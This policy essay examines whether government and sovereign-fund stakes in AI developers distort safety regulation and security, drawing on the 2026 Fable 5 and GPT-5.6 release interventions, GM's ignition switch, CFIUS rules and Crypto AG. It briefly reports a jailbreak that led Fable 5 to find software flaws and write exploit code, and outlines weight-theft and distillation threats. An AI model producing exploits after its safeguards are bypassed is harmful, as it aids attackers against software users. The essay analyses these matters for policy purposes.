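A government that owns shares in an AI developer loses money when its own regulators delay or block one of the company's models. If a blocked release took 10% off the value of a developer worth $850 billion, roughly OpenAI's value in March 2026, a government with a 5% stake would lose $4.25 billion. Quartz reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, fears such a stake would give the government a strong reason to go easy on safety rules.

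A state stake causes trouble only if officials care more about the government's money than about other people's, as most finance ministries do. A regulator who cared equally about everyone's money would already weigh the whole $85 billion against the harm the model might do, whoever owned the shares.

### Who would notice the loss?

If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $4.25 billion, roughly 0.2% of a federal deficit of about $2 trillion. The government already has a much larger interest in the company through tax. If investors pay $850 billion for the profits left after the 21% corporate tax, the tax is worth about $226 billion (850 × 21/79). The same 10% fall would cost the Treasury $22.6 billion in future tax, bringing the total loss to about $26.8 billion. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI is losing money and many companies pay less than 21%. Still, a 5% stake seems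 to make the government's existing temptation to protect the company's value about a fifth larger.

However, no office keeps an account of the tax revenue a blocked model would have generated in 2035. Once a company is listed, anyone can multiply the fall in its share price by the number of shares the government owns and publish the loss the same afternoon.

A government stake would probably not influence the people who test models, because their salaries don't depend on the share price. In-Q-Tel's staff, by contrast, have had part of their pay invested in the companies they back. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could face a conflict of interest. His department announced most of the federal share deals that Hillman counted, and it also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.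 If Commerce also held the OpenAI shares, he would be accountable for both their price and any decision to hold a model back.

Voters might notice a fall in the fund's value if it paid them dividends, but only if the dividends were large. A 5% stake in OpenAI might pay each American about $6 a year, so a 10% fall would eventually cost each of them 60 cents a year. Under Sanders's plan, with a promised dividend of more than $1,000, the same fall across the industry would cost each person about $100, and voters would complain to the president.

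### Two models that Washington held back

In June 2026 the government intervened in two releases within two weeks. It had no known shares in either company, so the cases show how it used its power before any stake could affect its decisions.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says that infighting over how restrictive and compulsory the testing should be had delayed the order for weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, before the agencies had set up the testing. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that use it to defend software.

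Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Tom's Hardware calls these the first US export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

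Anthropic gave its side in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had a strong interest in the outcome, so its view that the problem was minor should be treated with some caution, although it says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick announced on June 30 that the bureau had withdrawn the controls. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they reach the wrong people. Fable 5 returned the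 next day after a 19-day absence.

OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it. But Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of an exploit in Firefox and Chrome but did not produce a working one. On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to a few customers the government had approved. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that the administration expected the delay to give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got access.

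CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House then cleared the model. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the public launch was set for July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

No law required OpenAI to wait. Testing under the order was voluntary, and the order's framework did not exist yet. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company limited the release at the government's request. But Anthropic's models were still under export controls that week, so OpenAI could guess that refusing might lead to similar controls.

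### What a stake would have changed

The government made a request of OpenAI, which had offered it shares, but gave an order to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court. This could look like favoritism even though the government owned no shares in either company. Timing may also explain the difference, since Anthropic's model was already public when Amazon's researchers found the hole in its safeguards, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched its model and was willing to wait. No public evidence shows that the offer of shares made a difference. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, though, officials would have had a hard time persuading anyone that the stake played no part.

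Both decisions also depended on officials' judgment. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI made a similar complaint about release standards. Outsiders can check whether a regulator followed a published rule, such as one barring any model with a certain test result, but a financial motive is very hard to detect when officials decide case by case. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes what followed as a "fragile truce", an unusual description of relations between a company and its licensing office.

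Neither intervention lasted long enough to cost a shareholder close to 10%. OpenAI's customers got the model less than two weeks late, which probably didn't move the company's $850 billion valuation much. The temptation would be strongest if testers wanted to block a model for a year or permanently, which did not happen in either case.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors is the best American evidence on whether a government regulates a company less strictly when it owns part of it. The Treasury took about 61% of the carmaker in July 2009, as it left bankruptcy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014) reports that GM's stock market listing in November 2010 reduced the stake to 32%, and that the Treasury then sold no shares for two years. It still held 500 million shares, so each one-dollar fall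 in GM's share price cut the value of its stake by $500 million. It sold its last shares in December 2013.

On February 7, 2014, GM told the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it was recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine, power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States for the defect, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. NHTSA had been receiving information about the switch since 2003.

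Critics of the bailout suspected that state ownership had influenced the failure. Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center asked Congress to examine whether it had, according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014). When reporters asked Attorney General Eric Holder about the connection, he said, "I’m not sure that is necessarily true," and declined to say more.

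*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, is the most detailed inquiry. Readers can compare its timeline with the Treasury's.

| Date | Treasury's stake in GM | What NHTSA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | None | Rejected a proposal to investigate air bags that failed to open, without recording why |
| February 2010 | About 61% | Two employees read a new crash report, and neither passed on its findings |
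| 2010 | About 61% until November | A screener reconsidered the 2007 proposal, then dropped it because the complaint rate was falling |
| May 2011 | About 32% | Ranked the Chevrolet Cobalt fourth of 22 models for deaths in air bag incidents, but opened no investigation |
| 2012 and 2013 | 32%, falling to zero | Read one of 13 GM field reports that may have concerned the switch |

NHTSA made its worst mistake in 2007, twenty months before the government owned any of GM. It rejected a proposal that listed four deaths and 29 crashes. Staff told the auditors that the panel thought the air bags had stayed shut because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. That reasoning reflected a poor understanding of how air bags work. A Wisconsin state trooper had already identified the switch as a likely cause, but the two employees who read his report didn't note this.

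The auditors found equally ordinary reasons for what NHTSA missed while the Treasury owned part of GM. One of the two employees who read the 2010 crash report said that screening for safety problems wasn't his job. GM's field reports went unread because GM had started sending them as .docx files, which NHTSA's software could not open, and nobody noticed until after the recall.

From the time in 2013 when screeners had to start recording their reasons until the recall, NHTSA's first screener forwarded only 3% of complaints about the recalled cars (27 of 926), compared with his usual rate of about 10%. That looks like leniency, but in 2014 he had about 330 complaints a day to sort, spent a few seconds on each, and gave low priority to engine trouble, which is how a stalled car appears on a form. The auditors did not publish his rate for other carmakers, so the gap may have nothing to do with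 GM.

NHTSA was also lenient with companies the government did not own. The head of its defects office told the auditors that the agency relied on an "honor system". Another manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff asked about inconsistencies around the start of 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required reports for about ten years. Brookings' *Capture by Main Street*, written during Toyota's recalls, suggested that carmakers' influence may have compromised the agency's handling of Toyota. A regulator protecting the state's investment in a competitor would be expected to treat Toyota more harshly.

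Jobs in the industry may also make regulators more lenient. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that the inspector general once counted 16 former NHTSA employees working for the auto industry, four of them former heads of the agency, but found no evidence of undue influence on investigations.

Other inquiries reached similar conclusions about the switch. The Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had a political reason to blame Obama's bailout. Yet its staff report begins its list of failures with the finding that NHTSA had "ample information" to spot a possible defect by 2007, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review*. The staff would surely have put pressure from the Treasury first if they had found any. NHTSA admitted that it had not understood the technology and had not been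 skeptical enough of GM, according to Michigan Public's *Safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015).

This evidence does not rule out that ownership had an effect. The auditors examined how NHTSA collects and analyzes data, not whether anyone wanted to protect the Treasury's shares. A manager who sensed that his superiors wanted to avoid trouble with GM might document as little as one who was overworked.

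A better test would compare how readily NHTSA investigated GM before, during and after state ownership, with Ford and Toyota as controls. Nobody seems to have published one. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) made part of this possible by compiling every defect investigation that NHTSA opened and closed between 2009 and 2021, covering 187 manufacturers. But their records start in the year the Treasury bought its GM shares, so they contain almost nothing from before. The years after the sale begin with the ignition-switch scandal, which would have made NHTSA stricter with GM whoever owned it.

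In a 2010 Rasmussen poll, taken long before the recall and described in The Truth About Cars' *Poll*, 48% of Americans said the government's stakes in GM and Chrysler gave it a conflict of interest in regulating their competitors, and 25% disagreed. Only 25% thought officials were criticizing Toyota to help GM.

The GM case is somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor match for the AI proposals. The Treasury held the government's GM shares, while the Department of Transportation regulated the cars. Mid-level staff made most of NHTSA's decisions about GM and had little contact with the people managing the investment. In June 2026, by contrast, a cabinet secretary whose department buys shares in companies was personally involved in deciding when an AI model could go on sale.

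### Britain's investor and its testers

In Britain, the same department invests in AI companies and tests AI models for safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that launched in April 2026 to buy shares in British AI companies. It also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reports that the fund's chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the venture firm Balderton and that some of the fund's staff come from the institute.

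EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reports that the fund has bought stakes in three startups and given six others time on state supercomputers. The fund does not disclose the sums but says it typically invests £1 million to £10 million. The companies it is backing include Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing new learning algorithms, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026).

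The main separation between the fund and the institute is that the institute is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release, so the fund could not use it to get a company permission to launch. Both bodies answer to the same minister, and accounts of the fund's launch mention no rule that keeps its staff from seeing the institute's test results, though an internal one may exist. The fund also offers its companies help to "navigate and shape regulatory innovation", in ITPro's words, which could conflict with the department's duty to advise on how strictly to regulate them.

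The money at stake is small. If a company in which the fund had invested £10 million lost half its value, the fund would lose £5 million, or 1% of its budget. Personal ties are more likely to cause trouble. Somebody who tested models last year and chooses investments this year knows what the testers look for and whom to call about it. (The same experience could help the fund avoid companies that are careless about safety, and the department presumably moved these people because they understand AI.)

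The conflict is mostly hypothetical so far, because the leading models the institute tests come largely from American companies in which the fund has no stake. Ineffable Intelligence could change that if its learning algorithms produce a frontier model. The institute would then be testing a model from a company its own department partly owned, and outsiders could compare how much it published about that model and about American ones.

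### Could an owner make a company safer?

State ownership could plausibly make a developer more careful. If a model causes $500 billion of damage, a private investor with 5% of an $850 billion company loses at most $42.5 billion, but a government has to deal with all of the damage. The government therefore has more reason to want caution. As an owner, it might also learn about problems that the company hides from regulators, vote against a risky launch, and accept lower profits for a few years.

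Some evidence from China supports this. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (2025) finds that a system for holding executives of state-owned companies to account reduced the companies' environmental violations. The effect was stronger where ordinary supervision was weak, for instance in regions with less efficient courts, and where executives had more reason to pursue short-term profit. A state owner apparently can enforce rules that regulators and courts enforce badly. But the Chinese state did this by threatening executives at companies it controlled, and a government with 5% of OpenAI could not discipline Sam Altman.

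The GM case is evidence against the idea that owners see more. PropertyCasualty360's *U.S. Government Said Unaware of GM Faulty Switches in Bailout* (2014) cites a special inspector general who said the government's auto task force had "significant leverage" during GM's bankruptcy and made the final decisions. The task force still did not learn about the faulty switch. Harry Wilson, one of its members, said it never met the lower-level engineers and that the problem seemed to have been "stuck at the mid-level of the engineering department" (Fox Business, *Auto task force member*). NHTSA, which had no stake in GM, had the trooper's report in its files.

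The two AI cases also suggest that a government doesn't need shares in a company to check its safety. CAISI tested both companies' models without any. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside its testers, computing power for its research and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. These promises are far more useful for safety than quarterly accounts, and the government got them through its regulatory power. Even Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, seems not to have needed its shares to find the hole in Fable 5's safeguards, since the model was on general release.

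Shareholder votes help a government police safety only if it can choose how to cast them and knows what it wants. If it held shares in an AI developer on terms like those of its Intel stake, it would have to vote with the board in most cases, even for a launch that its own testers opposed. It owned a majority of GM, but the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bailout for Congress, could not tell whether the Treasury's aim was better fuel efficiency, American manufacturing jobs or some combination, because officials had cited each at different times.

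A small government stake would also do little to relieve the pressure for quick profit. OpenAI would still need billions of dollars from other investors, because giving the government shares brings in no cash.

The argument works best for a stake like the one in Sanders's bill, with half the votes, because such an owner could stop a launch. It would also lose $42.5 billion if the decision cut the value of an $850 billion company by 10%, ten times what a 5% holder would lose. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel avoids this problem because its holder can veto a decision without losing money on it.

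## Does a state investor make an AI developer more secure or less?

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable thing a thief could take from a frontier AI developer. Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a thief with the weights gets the model without paying for it. The thief can also strip out the safeguards and pass the model on, and the developer cannot recall it.

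Training methods are worth stealing too. RAND, an American research organization, considers them much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' heads. A developer also holds its users' conversations, which may include medical worries, company plans and drafts of government papers. A company like DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, still has its methods and its users' data to protect.

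Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services may all want some of what an AI developer protects, and any of them may recruit one of its employees. A state investor could help keep them out, or could itself want access.

### Five levels of protection

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for model weights, which others in the field have since adopted. Their report lists 38 ways to attack a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop. The wording below follows *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

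| Level | What the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets by opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

The top two levels mainly concern attacks by states. A spy agency might fail to breach an SL4 system in a routine operation but succeed once its government makes the theft a priority.

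Developers' public promises mostly stop short of protection against states that set out to steal their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic's standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states that target its weights. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

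As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of model weight theft. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful spy has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice the theft.

Developers have had trouble with simpler security problems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five people told Reuters some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded from the case that AI companies should limit what employees can access, a step that requires no government help.

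### What a government can add

Only a government can provide some kinds of security help. Its spies may learn that a foreign intelligence service is planning to break into a particular company, and AI developers have no access to that classified information. A government can also check job applicants against secret records. Anthropic said in its listing documents that people keep applying to it under false identities, and an ordinary reference check may miss one that another state has carefully prepared.

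Companies can buy part of this expertise by hiring former officials. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far this year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security and has a former head of the NSA, Paul Nakasone, on its board. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a former deputy director of the CIA, David Cohen, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council. These former officials know how spies work, but they presumably don't know what the agencies have learned since they left.

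A developer has to get current intelligence from the government agencies themselves, and they have been helping without owning any known shares in the leading American developers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies were copying American models by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The warning was public, so a developer with no ties to the government could use it too.

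The NSA also works directly with the developers against foreign spies who, it said in December, "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency gave national security as its reason and did not mention holding shares in the developers.

The NSA may want something in return for protecting AI developers. Earlier in the week that it announced its collaboration with them, there were reports that it had asked American developers to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say in its announcement whether the reports were true. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has its own interest in what a developer's models discover. A developer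 that relies on the agency for protection would find such a request hard to refuse, whether or not the government owned part of the company.

### Would a stake improve the help?

A government that owned 5% of an AI developer would lose money if a theft made the developer's models less valuable. But even without a stake, it has a much stronger reason to prevent the theft, because it would have to deal with whoever got the weights.

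It could even do harm to reserve the help for companies in which the state owns shares. A foreign service that wants an American frontier model can steal it from whichever developer is easiest to rob. Suppose three developers have equally good models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 27%. If government help cuts the risk to 2% at one company, the overall chance falls only to 21%. If it cuts the risk to 2% at all three, the chance is about 6%. (The percentages are invented, but protecting only one company would leave most of the risk in place under any similar assumptions.)

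A board observer would also create another set of board papers to guard. These might describe unreleased models or weaknesses in the company's defenses, and they would end up on government computers, which are not always safe. Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The better argument for a stake is that a state shareholder could pay for security and insist on it through a contract or a veto. Closing the security gaps takes a lot of spending on hardware, buildings and staff, and a young company may prefer to spend that money on its next model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which attempts to define what the highest security level requires, cites government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for enclosures that block radio signals. An intelligence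 agency knows how to build those, but it could just as well make security a condition of a classified contract and cover the expense in the contract price, without taking a stake.

Money from a developer's own government could also replace money from a foreign government, which improves security for a small developer choosing between the two. This benefit does not apply to OpenAI's proposed gift of shares, because the gift would bring in no cash.

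### Gulf money in the leading American developers

Abu Dhabi created the investment firm MGX after ChatGPT set off a race for AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) describes it as backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth. Its founding partners were the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, and investors have committed $49 billion to its first fund. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is an older, more conventional sovereign fund that manages more than $580 billion.

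| Developer | Fund | Known investments | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round in May, bought more in the November stock market listing | Votes on the shares from the listing; the rest undisclosed |
| Anthropic | QIA | Rounds of $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May | Undisclosed |
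| OpenAI | MGX | 2025 round at a $300 billion valuation; co-led a $122 billion round in 2026 | Undisclosed |
| xAI | MGX | Rounds of $6 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| xAI | QIA | The same two rounds | Undisclosed |

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese) and The National (2026) are the main sources for MGX's purchases, and Zawya is the source for the dates of QIA's investments in Anthropic. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and later went public, so xAI's former investors received SpaceX shares.

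The funds have not published what percentages they own. In each of the three Anthropic rounds that QIA joined, the new shares came to between 6.7% and 7.9% of the company and were split among many investors. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC was one of the two leaders of the February round (QIA, 2026) and has attracted far less suspicion than the Gulf funds.

MGX's stake in Anthropic is easier to estimate. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the stake had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on November 19. That is about 2% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. The actual stake could be larger or smaller, because its value also includes what MGX paid and Anthropic's value has changed since May. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported in February that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars.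 An investment of that size at February's valuation of $380 billion could not have gained close to $20 billion by November, so MGX must have invested much more or bought a good part of its stake earlier at a lower price.

### Amodei's memo

Anthropic was slower than its rivals to take Gulf money. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares, but the money went to FTX rather than Anthropic.

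In July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that taking it would probably enrich dictators, and he was not happy about that. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on.

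Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave the funds no power over the company. He distinguished these from building large training clusters in the Gulf, which he opposed because authoritarian governments could use control of the hardware for military advantage or to pressure democracies. He blamed competition for the change of policy, saying that other companies had been willing to go further than Anthropic and that Anthropic would fall behind if it refused the money altogether.

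In the memo, Amodei also gives the best objection to his own plan. He wrote that an investor that might put in billions more next year has some soft power today, even if it has no formal rights. His answer was to see how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if the investors asked for any.

Less than two months later, Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). No public evidence shows that either fund has asked for or received a concession, but a private conversation about future funding probably wouldn't leave any.

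### What CFIUS examines

The Treasury leads CFIUS, the committee of government departments that screens foreign investments in the United States. In a hypothetical case, a Gulf state fund pays $2 billion for 0.5% of an American developer worth $400 billion.

CFIUS first asks whether the buyer is foreign, as a Gulf state fund is, and whether the deal could give that buyer control. Control means the power to decide important matters at the company, and it can come from a contract as well as from votes. An ordinary 0.5% holding falls far short of control.

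A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review some investments that don't give the investor control, if the company deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Whether a language model counts as critical technology depends largely on export rules, which have changed several times since January 2025. Even if the model doesn't count, its developer may be covered because of the data it holds. The rules apply to companies that hold certain kinds of information, such as health details, on more than a million people, and many users discuss their health with chatbots.

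Even then, CFIUS has jurisdiction only if the investment gives the fund at least one of these:

1. A board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate someone to either.
2. Access to technical information that is not public and that someone would need to develop or produce the critical technology.
3. A part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

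CFIUS can't review the $2 billion investment if it comes with none of these rights. If the fund gets an observer seat, CFIUS can review the deal, even if the fund invests only $500,000. Ordinary information rights don't count, because the rules exclude financial information about a company's performance, but a right to see how the developer trains its next model could well count.

When CFIUS does review a deal, it has 45 days, and another 45 if it opens an investigation. It can let the deal through, negotiate conditions such as a ban on visits to certain sites, or send the case to the president, who can block it. Many filings are voluntary, but a state-controlled fund has to file if it buys 25% or more of the votes in a company of this kind. A stake that size in a frontier developer would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

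The exemption for passive stakes makes sense if the danger comes from what an investor can see or decide. CFIUS could not usefully investigate every foreign pension fund that buys a few shares. But it relies on the parties to describe their relationship correctly. If an executive shows a passive investor the training plan for an unreleased model, the law may well cover that access, but CFIUS can't act until it finds out. The law also keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS looked at any of the purchases in the table.

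Before a company gets clearance for secret work, it has to tell another part of the government about foreign owners with 5% or more of any class of its shares, and about other foreign ties such as large debts. A developer that sold too large a stake to a Gulf fund could therefore find it harder to get the classified help described above.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in New York in November 2026. CFIUS's rules apply to listed companies too, but a foreign fund can now buy voting shares through a broker without negotiating with the company.

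Shareholder votes would give a state investor little influence at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes ordinary Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with almost none, held mainly by business partners. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, so a fund with 3% of the Class A shares would have about 1.5% of the vote. That vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, chooses the other four (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

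MGX has some Class A shares, since Anthropic sold no other kind to the public. The documents' cover pages don't give the class of shares the Gulf funds bought earlier. A fund owning more than 5% of the Class A shares would have to report it, but a stake of 2% or 3% would be below that threshold. Many large investors must also publish lists of their American shares every quarter.

The information rights and observer seats that early investors negotiate typically end when a company goes public, because it then has to publish its accounts and may not give favored shareholders important news first. If MGX or QIA ever had such rights at Anthropic, they have probably lost them.

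Most importantly for Amodei's worry about soft power, Anthropic now has many more sources of funding. It expects to net about $117 billion from the share sales, and it has $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 30. A Gulf fund that threatened to skip the next round would therefore have little leverage over it this year. But Anthropic's total commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it may need large investors again, especially if stock market investors lose confidence in AI.

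### Influence without rights

OpenAI still depends on private investors, and its latest round shows how their bargaining power can grow. In October 2026 it was in talks with MGX and the asset manager BlackRock to raise $30 billion, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early November it had cut the target to at most $20 billion and lowered the valuation it was seeking from as much as $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion. 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, which relays other reports, said a group of Emirati investors that included MGX would probably be the largest backer, with billions of dollars. If the group had promised $5 billion, the smaller target would have raised its share of the round from a sixth to a quarter.

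The stake would still be a small part of OpenAI, and the group would lose its own money if it damaged the company. But a chief executive who needs the funding round to close may agree to a meeting or a data center that a shareholder with a fraction of a percent could not demand. CFIUS rules do not cover influence that comes only from a company's hope of future investment.

MGX also invests in competing developers. In October its directors reviewed its investments and noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was publicly traded yet. Investors routinely see revenue figures, and these won't help anyone build a model. Still, a firm chaired by a national security adviser can compare the leading American developers' finances, and someone could easily reveal a technical detail while discussing why one of them is growing faster.

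Data centers create a more serious risk because they can put the weights themselves within a foreign state's reach. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. To serve a model from there, OpenAI would have to load its weights onto machines in the Emirates. Encryption protects weights in storage and, on some chips, while the model is running, but the host state controls the land, the electricity, the police and the visas of the people who guard the building. It could give skilled attackers months of physical access to the machines, and SL5 is supposed to withstand that kind of operation.

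A developer can limit the damage by keeping its newest models and its training runs at home, and Washington can attach security conditions when it licenses the chips. But the developer's customers would still rely on the site, and the host could threaten to switch it off. MGX also has this kind of influence outside the Gulf. It has bought Aligned Data Centers with partners, and it plans a site in France with Mistral and the state bank Bpifrance. That site would have up to three gigawatts of capacity, with priority for Mistral.

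None of this requires MGX to own shares in the company that uses the computers. Zinner makes a similar point about Anthropic's suppliers, whose contracts cover matters such as unpaid rent and give them rights that their shares do not. A government worried about foreign influence on a developer would need to read the developer's leases and power contracts as well as its list of shareholders.

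## Do foreign customers and governments trust a company with a state shareholder?

Foreign customers of a company with a state shareholder fear most that it will help the state spy on them, and Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, did so. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. Soldiers, spies and diplomats used its machines to protect their messages, and the two agencies made the encryption on many of the machines easy to break. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a 96-page internal CIA history and a German account of the operation. More than 120 countries used Crypto's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The company made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else.

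### Influence before ownership

American influence over Crypto began almost twenty years before the purchase. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied the US Army with cipher machines during the Second World War and was a friend of William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist. In 1951, Hagelin agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the US government approved, in return for up to $700,000 to cover lost sales. A further agreement in 1960 paid him $855,000, plus $70,000 a year. In 1967, Crypto released its first all-electronic machine, the H-460, whose inner workings came entirely from the NSA.

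The United States thus got Crypto, a foreign company, to sell a machine of American design before it owned any of the company. It bought Crypto largely because Hagelin was nearing 80 and might sell or die. The CIA and the BND split the price of about $5.75 million equally. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's role. As owners, the agencies controlled hiring, design and sales targets.

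### How the machines gave messages away

A cipher machine of this kind turns a secret key into a long stream of numbers that looks random, and adds one number to each letter of the message. The receiver uses the same key to produce the same stream, then subtracts it. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realized that a skilled mathematician could design a circuit whose stream seemed endless but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern.

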